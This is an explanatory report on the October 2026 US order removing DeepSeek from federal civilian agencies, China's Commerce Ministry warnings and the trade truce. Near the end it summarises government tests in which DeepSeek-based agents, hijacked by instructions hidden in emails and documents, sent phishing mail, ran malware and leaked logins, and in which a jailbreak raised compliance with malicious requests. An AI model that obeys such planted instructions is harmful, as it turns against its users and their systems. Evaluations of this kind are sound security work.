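# China's threat of countermeasures over the US ban on DeepSeek, autumn 2026

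## The US order against DeepSeek and the trade truce around it

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order barring the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it would take "all necessary measures" against acts that substantively harm China's interests. Beijing has issued similar warnings in earlier technology disputes and followed some of them with countermeasures, meaning steps it presents as its answer to a specific foreign act, such as a sanction, an export ban or a purchasing ban. At the time of the order, the two governments were also observing a trade truce, under which China had suspended several of its measures against American companies.

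### DeepSeek

Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. is a privately owned developer of large language models, AI that writes text and computer code on request. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as one of China's leading and best-known AI companies. It came to wide attention abroad in January 2025. According to ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*, its low-cost models set off a fall in stock markets around the world that month because investors began to doubt that the American lead in AI would last.

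People can use a DeepSeek model in two ways, and the difference matters for the order. They can use DeepSeek's own app or website, which sends their prompts to the company's servers in China. Or they can download the model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, which means that anyone can copy the files that make up the trained model. An American company that runs its own copy doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek. Much of the models' appeal to American firms is that they are widely available in the United States and mostly free to use. A firm pays for little besides computing, and it can retrain the model on its own data and build the result into a product under its own name.

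American officials also accuse DeepSeek of distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the part of DHS that helps protect civilian government networks) issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek and five other China-based companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from leading American models since at least late 2024. Beijing has dismissed such claims. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) points out that the DHS order does not cite the advisory. DHS had issued the order more than six weeks earlier.

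### The law behind the order

DHS relied on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. §§ 1321–1328), which gives the US government a standing procedure for barring a supplier from its purchases and networks. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive that told executive agencies to stop using antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

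The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. The council investigates a supplier and, if it considers the risk unacceptable, can recommend exclusion, removal or both. Exclusion means that agencies may no longer buy from the supplier. Removal means that they must take out and replace what they already have. The council sends its recommendation to the official responsible for the systems in question: the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies. Each decides independently and may adopt, modify or decline the recommendation, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

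The supplier has two chances to object. The council must notify the supplier of its recommendation, and the supplier then has 30 days to respond. The officials can decide how far to consider its arguments and may act at any time after the 30 days. On that timetable, the council would have notified DeepSeek by late June 2026. After an order is issued, the supplier has 60 days from receiving notice to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The government publishes the orders, including DHS's order on DeepSeek, but not the council's recommendations.

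The first published order under the act excluded the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis from contracts that involve the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published it on 18 September 2025, but it had taken effect about ten weeks earlier, on 11 July, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Since the Acronis order was also published late, the longer delay in the DeepSeek case is only weak evidence that Washington held that order back for diplomatic reasons.

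### What DHS ordered

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order, numbered 2026-01 and dated 24 July 2026, with a copy to Russell Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. DHS released it 87 days later, on 19 October, as an appendix to a notice signed by its general counsel, James H. Percival II. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters report, came out that morning. The notice appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, as document 2026-21447.

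In a section on risks, DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese law gives the state's intelligence and cyber services extensive authority to enter private companies' infrastructure. It said DeepSeek collects personal information from anyone who opens an account, and that federal employees or vendors who type prompts into its applications may be sending sensitive data to China. DHS added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cited outside research into flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which introduces a BBC report, said the department had not specified the threats. That is wrong, although DHS puts much of its case in terms of what "may" or "could" happen.

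Most of these concerns apply to DeepSeek's own app and website. When an agency runs the model on its own hardware, the prompts stay there, and only the concern about malware and vulnerabilities still applies directly. DHS banned both kinds of use. Beijing calls the security argument a pretext for containing China.

The order imposes two duties. First, agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliated entities and their products from procurement. DHS specified that this ban covers online marketplaces, agencies' lists of approved products and the equipment lists of their service providers.

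The second duty is to remove DeepSeek's and its affiliates' products from agency systems at once, or else seek an exception. The duty also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is probably the hardest part of the order to carry out. An agency can easily check whether its staff have the DeepSeek app on their phones, but it is much harder to find out whether an American vendor's document-search tool contains a retrained DeepSeek model, since the vendor could download the weights without signing a contract with DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking such products a major challenge. In Bot Mutiny's account, the third-party wording appears in the removal duty but not in the purchasing ban. This makes little practical difference, because an agency that bought such a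 product would have to remove it immediately.

An agency that cannot comply has 60 days from the order's "issuance" to apply in writing for an exception. It must give a compelling justification, for example that removal would impair a mission-critical function or that the national interest calls for keeping the product, and describe any other safeguards it could use. CISA approves or refuses the request in writing. DHS does not explain in the notice how to count the 60 days. If they are counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. If they are counted from publication, it is 19 December. The September date fits the wording better. DeepSeek's deadline for an appeal depends on when the government gave it notice.

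Until the products are gone, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to watch traffic entering and leaving their networks, log more of it, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity.

Orders under the 2018 act also bind government contractors. A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, forbids contractors to supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract, and requires them to check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, during the work, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes. It is unclear what counts as "use". A National Law Review article on the Acronis order warned that contractors can only speculate until the officials who write the procurement rules address the question. The same uncertainty would arise, for example, for a consultancy whose programmers write code for a federal client with a coding assistant built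 on DeepSeek.

### What the order leaves alone, and the bans before it

The order covers the civilian agencies of the executive branch, which number 102 according to press reports. It does not apply to those agencies' national security systems or to the compartmented systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The armed forces and the intelligence agencies fall under other officials. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), as may federal employees at home on personal computers.

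Several earlier bans had already closed parts of the American public sector to DeepSeek:

- Congress has forbidden DeepSeek's tools on its own premises since early 2025, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *USA giver egne myndigheder forbud mod brug af kinesisk AI* (2026).
- The US Commerce Department told its staff by mass email in 2025 that it "broadly prohibited" access to DeepSeek on all government-furnished equipment. The email, which Reuters saw and ARPU relays, covered apps, desktop programs and websites.
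- The executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia imposed restrictions in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) recorded at the time. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, banned DeepSeek from state devices and state-run networks on 11 February 2025.
- In December 2025 Congress passed a law against the use of DeepSeek in the national security systems of the intelligence agencies.

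American allies had also restricted DeepSeek. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025. The DHS order replaced a patchwork of US departmental rules with one rule for the civilian government, and added the purchasing ban and the duty to check other companies' products for DeepSeek.

Press coverage has not identified any civilian agency that was using DeepSeek when DHS issued the order. The Commerce Department, at least, should have had little to remove, because its staff had been under a ban for more than a year. DeepSeek also gives most of its models away, so it will probably lose few sales directly. The order may matter more to American vendors, who now have a reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of anything they hope to sell to the federal government.

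### The Commerce Ministry and its three lists

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the country's export controls and most of its trade retaliation. It also issues most of Beijing's warnings to foreign governments and companies in technology disputes. Much of China's retaliation consists of putting particular foreign companies on one of three lists.

The export control list names foreign entities to which exporters in China may not send dual-use goods, software or technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The unreliable entity list names foreign companies that China can bar from trading with it or investing in it. The countermeasures list names foreign people and organisations that China has sanctioned under its law against foreign sanctions.

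The export control list is the greater threat to an American drone maker that buys its motors or batteries in China, because the company could suddenly lose its suppliers. The unreliable entity list is a bigger threat to a company with large sales or factories in China. Either list may have little effect on a firm that does no business with China.

### The trade truce

The truce dates from a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States agreed to halve a 20% tariff it had tied to the fentanyl trade. For a year, it also suspended port fees on Chinese ships and a rule that would have extended its export blacklists to subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company. China suspended new mineral export controls and much of the retaliation it had built up during 2025. Both governments left part of their tariffs in force.

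The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. News of a two-month extension came on 23 September, the month Trump received Xi in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the extra time would let both governments see how much they could agree on economically. China put its part into effect on 9 November, less than three weeks after its warning over DeepSeek. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the measures Beijing agreed to keep on hold, in most cases expressly until 10 January 2027.

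| Chinese measure | Position after the extension | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Additional tariffs on US goods | 24% stays suspended; 10% stays in force | State Council (China's cabinet) |
| Export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies | Waivers continue | Commerce Ministry |
| Unreliable entity list | Measures against 11 US firms stay suspended | Commerce Ministry |
| Export control list | Measures against 16 US firms stay suspended | Commerce Ministry |
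| Sanctions on five US-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | Stay suspended | Commerce Ministry |
| Special port fees on US-linked vessels | Stay suspended | Transport Ministry |
| Investigation into the security of shipping and shipbuilding supply chains | Stays suspended | Transport Ministry |

Beijing has only suspended the restrictions, not repealed them. The companies are still on the lists, and once the pause ends Beijing can reimpose the restrictions without a new measure or justification. The Commerce Ministry can threaten to do so in any dispute that comes up before January, including one unrelated to tariffs.

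On its face, the DeepSeek order falls outside the trade truce. It governs what American agencies buy and run, while the measures the two governments suspended concern tariffs, shipping, export controls and sanctions. The United States did not break any of its truce commitments by publishing the order.

The truce rests on unfinished talks. After the Washington summit, the two sides proposed a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, which would include American farm goods that made up roughly $17 billion of China's imports in 2024. They had not finalised it by 9 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China's tariff commission also attached a reservation to the extension, saying China would watch what the United States did next and adjust its own tariff countermeasures "as appropriate". The commission noted that American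 courts had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and that Washington had repeatedly said it intended to replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a provision of US trade law aimed at unfair foreign practices.

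## What China's Commerce Ministry said, and what followed

China replied to the DeepSeek order twice on 20 October 2026. At a regular briefing that afternoon, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave a short answer without a threat. That evening, the Commerce Ministry published a longer and sharper statement on its website, as a spokesperson's answer to a reporter's question. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026) carries the full Chinese text. The threat is in the statement's last sentence, after four paragraphs of protest, defence and appeal.

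### The Commerce Ministry's statement, clause by clause

The spokesperson began by saying that China had noted the situation, was strongly dissatisfied and firmly opposed the order. The ministry had used stronger language that summer. In July, after the Pentagon added Chinese research institutions to one of its lists, the ministry said that China "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the move. On lesser matters, it often says only that it opposes them.

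The spokesperson then defended China's AI sector, saying that the government gives weight to both development and security and keeps AI safe, controllable and reliable. The spokesperson cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as evidence, and added that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate and are popular with users around the world. This does not answer DHS's point that Chinese law also gives the state's intelligence and cyber services access to companies' infrastructure. Strict rules on how firms handle personal data do not rule out such access. The ministry also did not mention the fact most helpful to DeepSeek, that downloaded copies of its models send no prompts to China.

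In the third paragraph, the spokesperson accused Washington of disregarding the important consensus between the two presidents and the wider trade relationship, and of using "so-called national security" to justify discriminatory restrictions. The ministry called this a typical case of overstretching the concept of national security and using administrative power to suppress Chinese companies. It said the order seriously damages those companies' lawful rights and interests, distorts competition and disrupts normal AI business between the two countries. The spokesperson did not say which part of the presidents' consensus the order had breached. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the agreements from the year's earlier summits as covering trade and investment bodies, tariff cuts, communication about AI risks and the truce extension.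 None of these on its face limits what American agencies may refuse to buy.

The ministry then demanded that the United States correct its "wrong practice" immediately, stop suppressing Chinese companies and withdraw the restrictions, but it set no deadline.

After the demand, the spokesperson appealed to Washington to carry out the presidents' consensus, meet China halfway and "make good use" of the two countries' AI dialogue to build trust and manage differences. The dialogue had begun only a month earlier, with a September session in the United States during the two sides' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set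 up AI safety channel* (2026) described the result in terms of safety, as the American side had described the talks from the start. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制* (2026). The ministry was therefore proposing to handle a trade dispute in a forum that Washington wanted to reserve for AI risks.

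The spokesperson ended with the threat, saying that China would follow developments closely and take "all necessary measures" against any act that substantively harms its interests.

The threat is a looser commitment than it sounds. The ministry tied it to substantive harm to China's own interests, and Beijing decides when that has happened. The ministry said the DeepSeek order seriously damages the rights of Chinese companies, but did not say it does substantive harm to China's interests. The spokesperson also did not link the threat to the demand with an "otherwise", as the ministry does in other warnings. Washington could leave the order in place for years without meeting the stated condition for a reply. The ministry could also decide later that the harm had become substantive, for instance if American contractors began to drop DeepSeek's models from their commercial products too.

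*China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), a near-complete English version of the ministry's remarks that the Communist Party newspaper Global Times published the same night, keeps the condition. But it moves the defence of Chinese AI below the accusation and puts the threat, which the ministry had left to the end, in the headline and first sentence, so foreign readers see the threat as the main news.

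### The other replies of 20 October

At the Foreign Ministry, Mao Ning said that China consistently opposes overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) quotes her as adding, "We will resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies," but she made no demands or threats.

Mao had given almost the same answer in March 2025, after reports that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from their staff's devices. She said then that China opposes overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology, and that it would firmly safeguard its companies' rights (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). Over the next nineteen months, the American ban grew from a few bureaus' devices to the whole civilian government, but the Foreign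 Ministry's language barely changed. China's escalation came from its Commerce Ministry, the ministry with the means to retaliate.

That night the Commerce Ministry issued a second statement, on a different American measure. On 19 October, the day DHS released the DeepSeek order, the US State Department had announced sanctions on five Chinese entities for alleged theft of trade secrets. The sanctions froze assets and restricted financing, and their targets included a Shanghai computing company and the start-up investor MiraclePlus. The ministry called the accusation a smear and said that China's progress in AI came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. It urged Washington to correct its conduct soon and said it would otherwise take necessary measures.

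The word "otherwise" makes this threat more direct than the one over DeepSeek, although the measures threatened are "necessary" rather than "all necessary". Readers in China could easily miss the difference. *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业*, which Wallstreetcn reprinted from the Chinese edition of Global Times, opens by combining the two statements, so "otherwise" seems to apply to DeepSeek as well.

### How the wording compares with other warnings of 2026

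The ministry's 2026 warnings share most of their vocabulary. On 13 June, MOFCOM objected to the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", and accused the United States of disregarding the presidents' consensus, ignoring the broader trade relationship and overstretching national security. China retaliated nine days later. MOFCOM repeated these accusations in its DeepSeek statement, so they are no guide to whether China will retaliate. The warnings differ mostly in the sentence about what China will do.

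English versions can blur those differences. MOFCOM's own translation of the June warning has "resolute and effective" countermeasures, while Bloomberg's *China Rebukes US Over 'Military' Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026) has "resolute and forceful". The more useful distinction is between *biyao cuoshi* ("necessary measures"), which could mean anything from a diplomatic complaint to an export ban, and *fanzhi* (to counter or hit back), which commits the ministry to some form of retaliation. The ministry used *biyao cuoshi* in both statements of 20 October and did not use *fanzhi* in its answer on DeepSeek.

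| Date of warning | US act | What the ministry said China would do | Reply known by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Pentagon adds companies to the 1260H list | "Resolute and effective countermeasures" unless the US withdraws the listings; the US to bear the consequences | 22 June: export ban on 10 US entities, and a government purchasing ban on products of 46 US companies |
| 27 July | Officials speak of investigations and sanctions over distillation | "All necessary measures" against acts that cause substantive harm | None known |
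| 30 July | Telecoms regulator restricts foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots | "Resolutely take countermeasures" if the US persists | 5 August: package including tighter export controls on drones and their parts |
| 9 September | Security agencies' advisory on distillation | "Resolutely take countermeasures" if the US acts against Chinese AI companies on this ground | None known |
| 20 October | DeepSeek order | All necessary measures against acts that cause substantive harm | None known |
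| 20 October | Sanctions on five entities over trade secrets | Necessary measures in response unless the US corrects its conduct | None known |
| 7 November | Sanctions on two companies over Cuba | Reserves the right to take necessary measures | None known |
| 17 November | Limits on remote access to advanced chips | Will take countermeasures if the US persists | None known |
| 1 December | Official advisory on the risks of doing business in China | No threat, only demands | None threatened |

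The closest precedent for the DeepSeek threat is MOFCOM's warning of 27 July, which used the same formula, including the condition of substantive harm, in response to talk of punishing Chinese companies for distillation. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the warning was Beijing's first direct answer to American officials' accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled leading US models to build its Kimi K3. The conditional wording made sense in July, when Washington had only talked of sanctions. By 20 October DHS had issued and published its order, but the ministry still spoke as though the harm lay in the future.

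The ministry had taken a harder line on 9 September, when it said that China would resolutely retaliate if the United States took action to contain Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation", according to the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Less than six weeks later, the United States announced two measures against Chinese AI companies on the same day. The ministry responded to both in milder terms.

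The ministry may have thought its September condition had not been met. DHS based the DeepSeek order on data security and malware risk and did not cite distillation, and the State Department based the other sanctions on trade secret theft. But in July the ministry had treated "distillation" and "theft of U.S. intellectual property" as two labels for a single campaign against Chinese AI. In October it could have said that Washington had done what the ministry had warned against, but it chose not to.

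China acted soon after two of the warnings in the table. In June, MOFCOM (2026) said that the Pentagon's listings had left China "no choice but to take countermeasures". The package of 5 August came six days after the ministry threatened to retaliate over inverters and robots. In that warning, translated by Sinocism (2026), the ministry complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had ignored China's restraint. The United States then added more than 40 Chinese entities to its forced-labour list on 31 July, a day after senior trade officials from both countries had spoken by video. MOFCOM gave that as a further reason for acting.

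When MOFCOM announced the August package, it also called the package restrained and said that China would take further countermeasures if the United States insisted on new restrictions. On a plain reading, the DeepSeek order was such a restriction. It came from DHS, one of the two bodies whose conduct the package was meant to answer. DHS signed the order on 24 July, before the August warning, but published it well after. The ministry did not mention the warning in its October statement.

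On 7 November the ministry only reserved its right to act, the mildest threat in the table. But the spokesperson also complained that Washington had recently increased its pressure with a series of "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to Science and Technology Daily's *商务部新闻发言人就美制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026). The ministry had used the same Chinese phrase about the DeepSeek order, so it may well have had that order in mind.

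Ten days later the ministry again openly threatened retaliation, after the US Commerce Department announced limits on remote access to advanced semiconductors. The limits affect the computing power that Chinese AI developers rent abroad. If Washington "persisted", the ministry said, China would take countermeasures to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests, according to ifeng's *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026). The ministry had not mentioned sovereignty or development interests in its threat over DeepSeek. The difference fits the stakes, since the chip rule could slow the training of Chinese models, while the DeepSeek order takes away customers who mostly paid nothing.

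### From the threat to early December

By early December, no Chinese countermeasure tied to the DeepSeek order had come to light, and neither had a second Commerce Ministry statement on it. The remarks that MOFCOM (2026) posted in English from late October to mid-November are about other American measures, including a proposed rule on investment abroad, a Pentagon audit of research security, new forced-labour listings and FCC limits on testing laboratories. The newest item on a later version of the page, dated 27 November (MOFCOM, 2026), is about Chinese telecoms carriers' access to American internet telephone numbers. The English page omits the warnings of 7 and 17 November, so the ministry could have issued another statement on the order in Chinese that does not appear there.

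In mid-November the ministry posted remarks on "adjustment measures" to the unreliable entity list. The adjustments were probably part of the truce rather than retaliation, because China had just extended its suspension of measures against American companies on that list.

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed prohibiting or restricting exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to a dated headline in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：希望美方切实落实两国元首重要共识* (2026). DHS published its DeepSeek order three days later, so the proposal cannot have been a response to that announcement.

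The clearest view of how Beijing ranked the matter comes from 1 December. The day before, the State Department, DHS and the US Trade Representative had jointly warned companies about the risks of doing business in China under its new laws. The Commerce Ministry replied with a long list of what the United States had done to Chinese companies since the Busan meeting of October 2025. As Jiemian News' *商务部新闻发言人就美国发布中国商业风险提示答记者问* (2026) gives it, the list includes:

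- more than 20 measures by the FCC
- the rules on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power abroad
- sanctions on AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets
- proposed rules on American investment in China, and stricter reviews of foreign investment in the United States
- sanctions on Chinese companies over military ties, Xinjiang, Russia and Iran.

The ministry's list does not include the DeepSeek order. The trade-secrets sanctions on it are almost certainly those of 19 October, so the ministry named one of that day's two measures against Chinese AI companies and left out the other. It was replying to a document that DHS had helped to write. The omission suggests that, six weeks later, Beijing did not count the order among its main grievances. This is weak evidence, because the ministry presented the list as examples and did not name the Cuba sanctions either.

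In the meantime, Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Ng describes them holding hands and hugging briefly, amid friction over American limits on AI chips. In the opening remarks she reports, Xi spoke of building on progress and managing differences, Trump spoke of energy, Iran and sales of farm goods, and neither mentioned DeepSeek. They may have discussed it in private, but the meeting produced no known change to the order. The wider summit, which Russian President Vladimir Putin also attended, ended without a new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

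AI came up in Shenzhen as a safety question. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that Washington would focus on "superintelligence" there and hoped to agree on a channel for reporting risks and to compare methods of testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned summary on a market-news site, reported that the two presidents agreed on basic safety rules. It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place as planned, or whether China used it to raise the DeepSeek order. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

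### Signal, routine protest or speech to a home audience

Specialists have long disagreed about how much to read into Chinese warnings. Some think the warnings follow a usual sequence, from which an analyst can judge how close Beijing is to acting. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller made this case in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study of how Beijing signalled before and during military confrontations. They found that as a crisis worsened, warnings tended to come from more senior bodies and the wording of the threat tended to become more specific.

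The speaker's rank does not help predict which of the 2026 warnings led to retaliation, because every warning in the table came from a Commerce Ministry spokesperson answering a question. The wording is a somewhat better guide. The ministry openly threatened countermeasures before both of the year's retaliation packages, while none of its threats of "necessary measures" is known to have led to action. If that pattern held, Beijing would not act on the DeepSeek threat.

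Two cases are very little evidence for a code in the ministry's wording, and its threats of countermeasures on 9 September and 17 November had no known result. Another case points the other way. On 29 September 2025 the ministry protested against the American rule that extended export blacklists to subsidiaries, but promised only necessary measures (China Daily, 2025). Ten days later China announced some of the widest mineral export controls it had ever imposed. Anyone who took the mild wording as a sign of a mild response would have been wrong. China may have prepared those controls well before the protest, in which case the wording had little to do with them.

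The record is even harder to interpret because Beijing can take months to retaliate. The August package was partly a response to the FCC's decision to put foreign-made drones on its list of restricted equipment. MOFCOM had objected to that decision months earlier. Six quiet weeks after the DeepSeek threat are therefore not enough to show that Beijing has dropped it, particularly while the truce gives both governments a reason to hold back until January.

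Others would see the October statement as routine protest, which a ministry must issue whenever a foreign government names a Chinese company. Mao Ning's two nearly identical answers on DeepSeek and the reuse of the July formula fit this view well. It explains less well why the last sentence of the Commerce Ministry's statements changed so much. The ministry ended its 17 November statement with a promise of countermeasures and its 1 December statement with no threat. Routine may explain why the ministry spoke about DeepSeek and most of the words it used, but the choice of threat was deliberate.

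The third reading is that Beijing speaks partly to its own public. Much of the coverage in China was written for readers who wanted to hear that the ban would fail or hurt Americans. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) cited experts who expected the ban to raise the cost of AI and leave the global reach of Chinese models intact. In the article that Wallstreetcn reprinted, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, argued that companies without a choice of supplier may end up with riskier tools. The article also repeated the mistaken claim that DHS had not specified the security risks.

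In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested how the Chinese public reacts to such talk. They ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, varying what the government had said and whether it then acted. Respondents thought less of the government when it had explicitly threatened force and then done nothing. Vague threats raised approval even when no action followed. The experiments dealt with islands and military force, so they can't show how people judge a trade ministry in a dispute over software. If the result carries over, Beijing would lose little public support at home by never acting on a threat as vague as the one on DeepSeek. The promise of countermeasures over remote access to chips would be harder to abandon quietly.

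Besides the public at home, MOFCOM was addressing people in the United States with a commercial interest in opposing restrictions. In its July statement on distillation, it pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. It made a weaker appeal in October, when it said that the DeepSeek order disrupts normal business between the two countries' AI companies. Retaliation against American technology firms could have weakened that argument, since it would have hurt some of the businesses whose support the ministry was seeking.

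## Security measure or containment: the case for each

The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of discriminating against Chinese companies and of using "so-called national security" to suppress them. Either charge could be true without the other. An order can single out a Chinese company and still serve a security purpose, and a government with a real security concern may also be glad to see a rival lose customers. The published evidence on DeepSeek supports some parts of the order much better than others.

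### Data on servers in China

The American case is strongest against DeepSeek's own app and website, which keep their data within reach of China's intelligence services. According to *DeepSeek*, a briefing from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, the company stores users' prompts, account details and device data in China, along with the chatbot's answers. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, quotes DHS as writing that the models "present multiple threat vectors". DHS also wrote that DeepSeek may "track and digitally fingerprint users".

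People who use a chatbot every day paste in draft contracts, personnel questions and pieces of code. A single prompt rarely reveals much, but a few months of them would show what an office is working on and who works there. According to Bot Mutiny, DHS warned that foreign spies could draw "actionable intelligence" about Americans and government work from such data.

The security argument does not depend on proof that Beijing has ever asked DeepSeek for anything. If Beijing did ask, the company could hardly refuse, and outsiders would probably never find out. Federal agencies have plenty of other chatbots, so they give up little by avoiding the risk.

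Beijing could fairly reply that DHS published little specific evidence. Bot Mutiny's account of the notice includes no case in which DeepSeek passed American data to the Chinese state. The sources in the footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee's report and a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure. DHS also relied on the acquisition council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which the government has not released, so outsiders can't tell whether it had stronger evidence. For the app and website, DHS hardly needed more, because the location of the servers and the reach of Chinese law are enough to justify keeping government work off them.

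The same reasoning applies to any chatbot whose maker keeps its data in China, yet DHS banned only DeepSeek and its affiliates. By the time DHS issued the order, DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese open model. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. The order does not cover Z.ai. A security official might call that a gap for later orders to fill, since the 2018 act is applied one supplier at a time. The omission also counts against the view that DHS meant to hold back Chinese AI as a whole.

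### Flaws inside the downloaded models

Open weights give China its best technical argument, because people can run the models on their own computers in the United States, where Chinese intelligence law doesn't help Beijing read their files. NowSecure's research is about the phone app, so it doesn't support a ban on local copies either. The remaining argument for such a ban is DHS's warning about malware and vulnerabilities in the models themselves. The best public evidence of vulnerabilities comes from tests by other organizations.

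CAISI, which is housed at the standards institute NIST, ran the broadest of these evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested the weights on local machines, not through DeepSeek's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore apply to the copies an agency might download.

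The most relevant result concerns the hijacking of AI agents, which are models that can act for their users, for instance by reading and sending email. An attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

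The risk of hijacking weakens much of the argument that open weights are safe because a local copy need not contact China. A malicious email could hijack a local copy and make it send an agency's passwords to the sender. The attacker could be a criminal or any country's spies, so the danger has little to do with the Chinese state.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters less in government offices, because few employees there would ask a chatbot to help with a crime.

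These results are dated, since DeepSeek had released V4 by April 2026 and released another model a couple of days before the order became public, as Chen (2026) notes in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*. The weakness is also not common to all Chinese models. CAISI's July 2026 assessment drew on 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each test, placing hostile text in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

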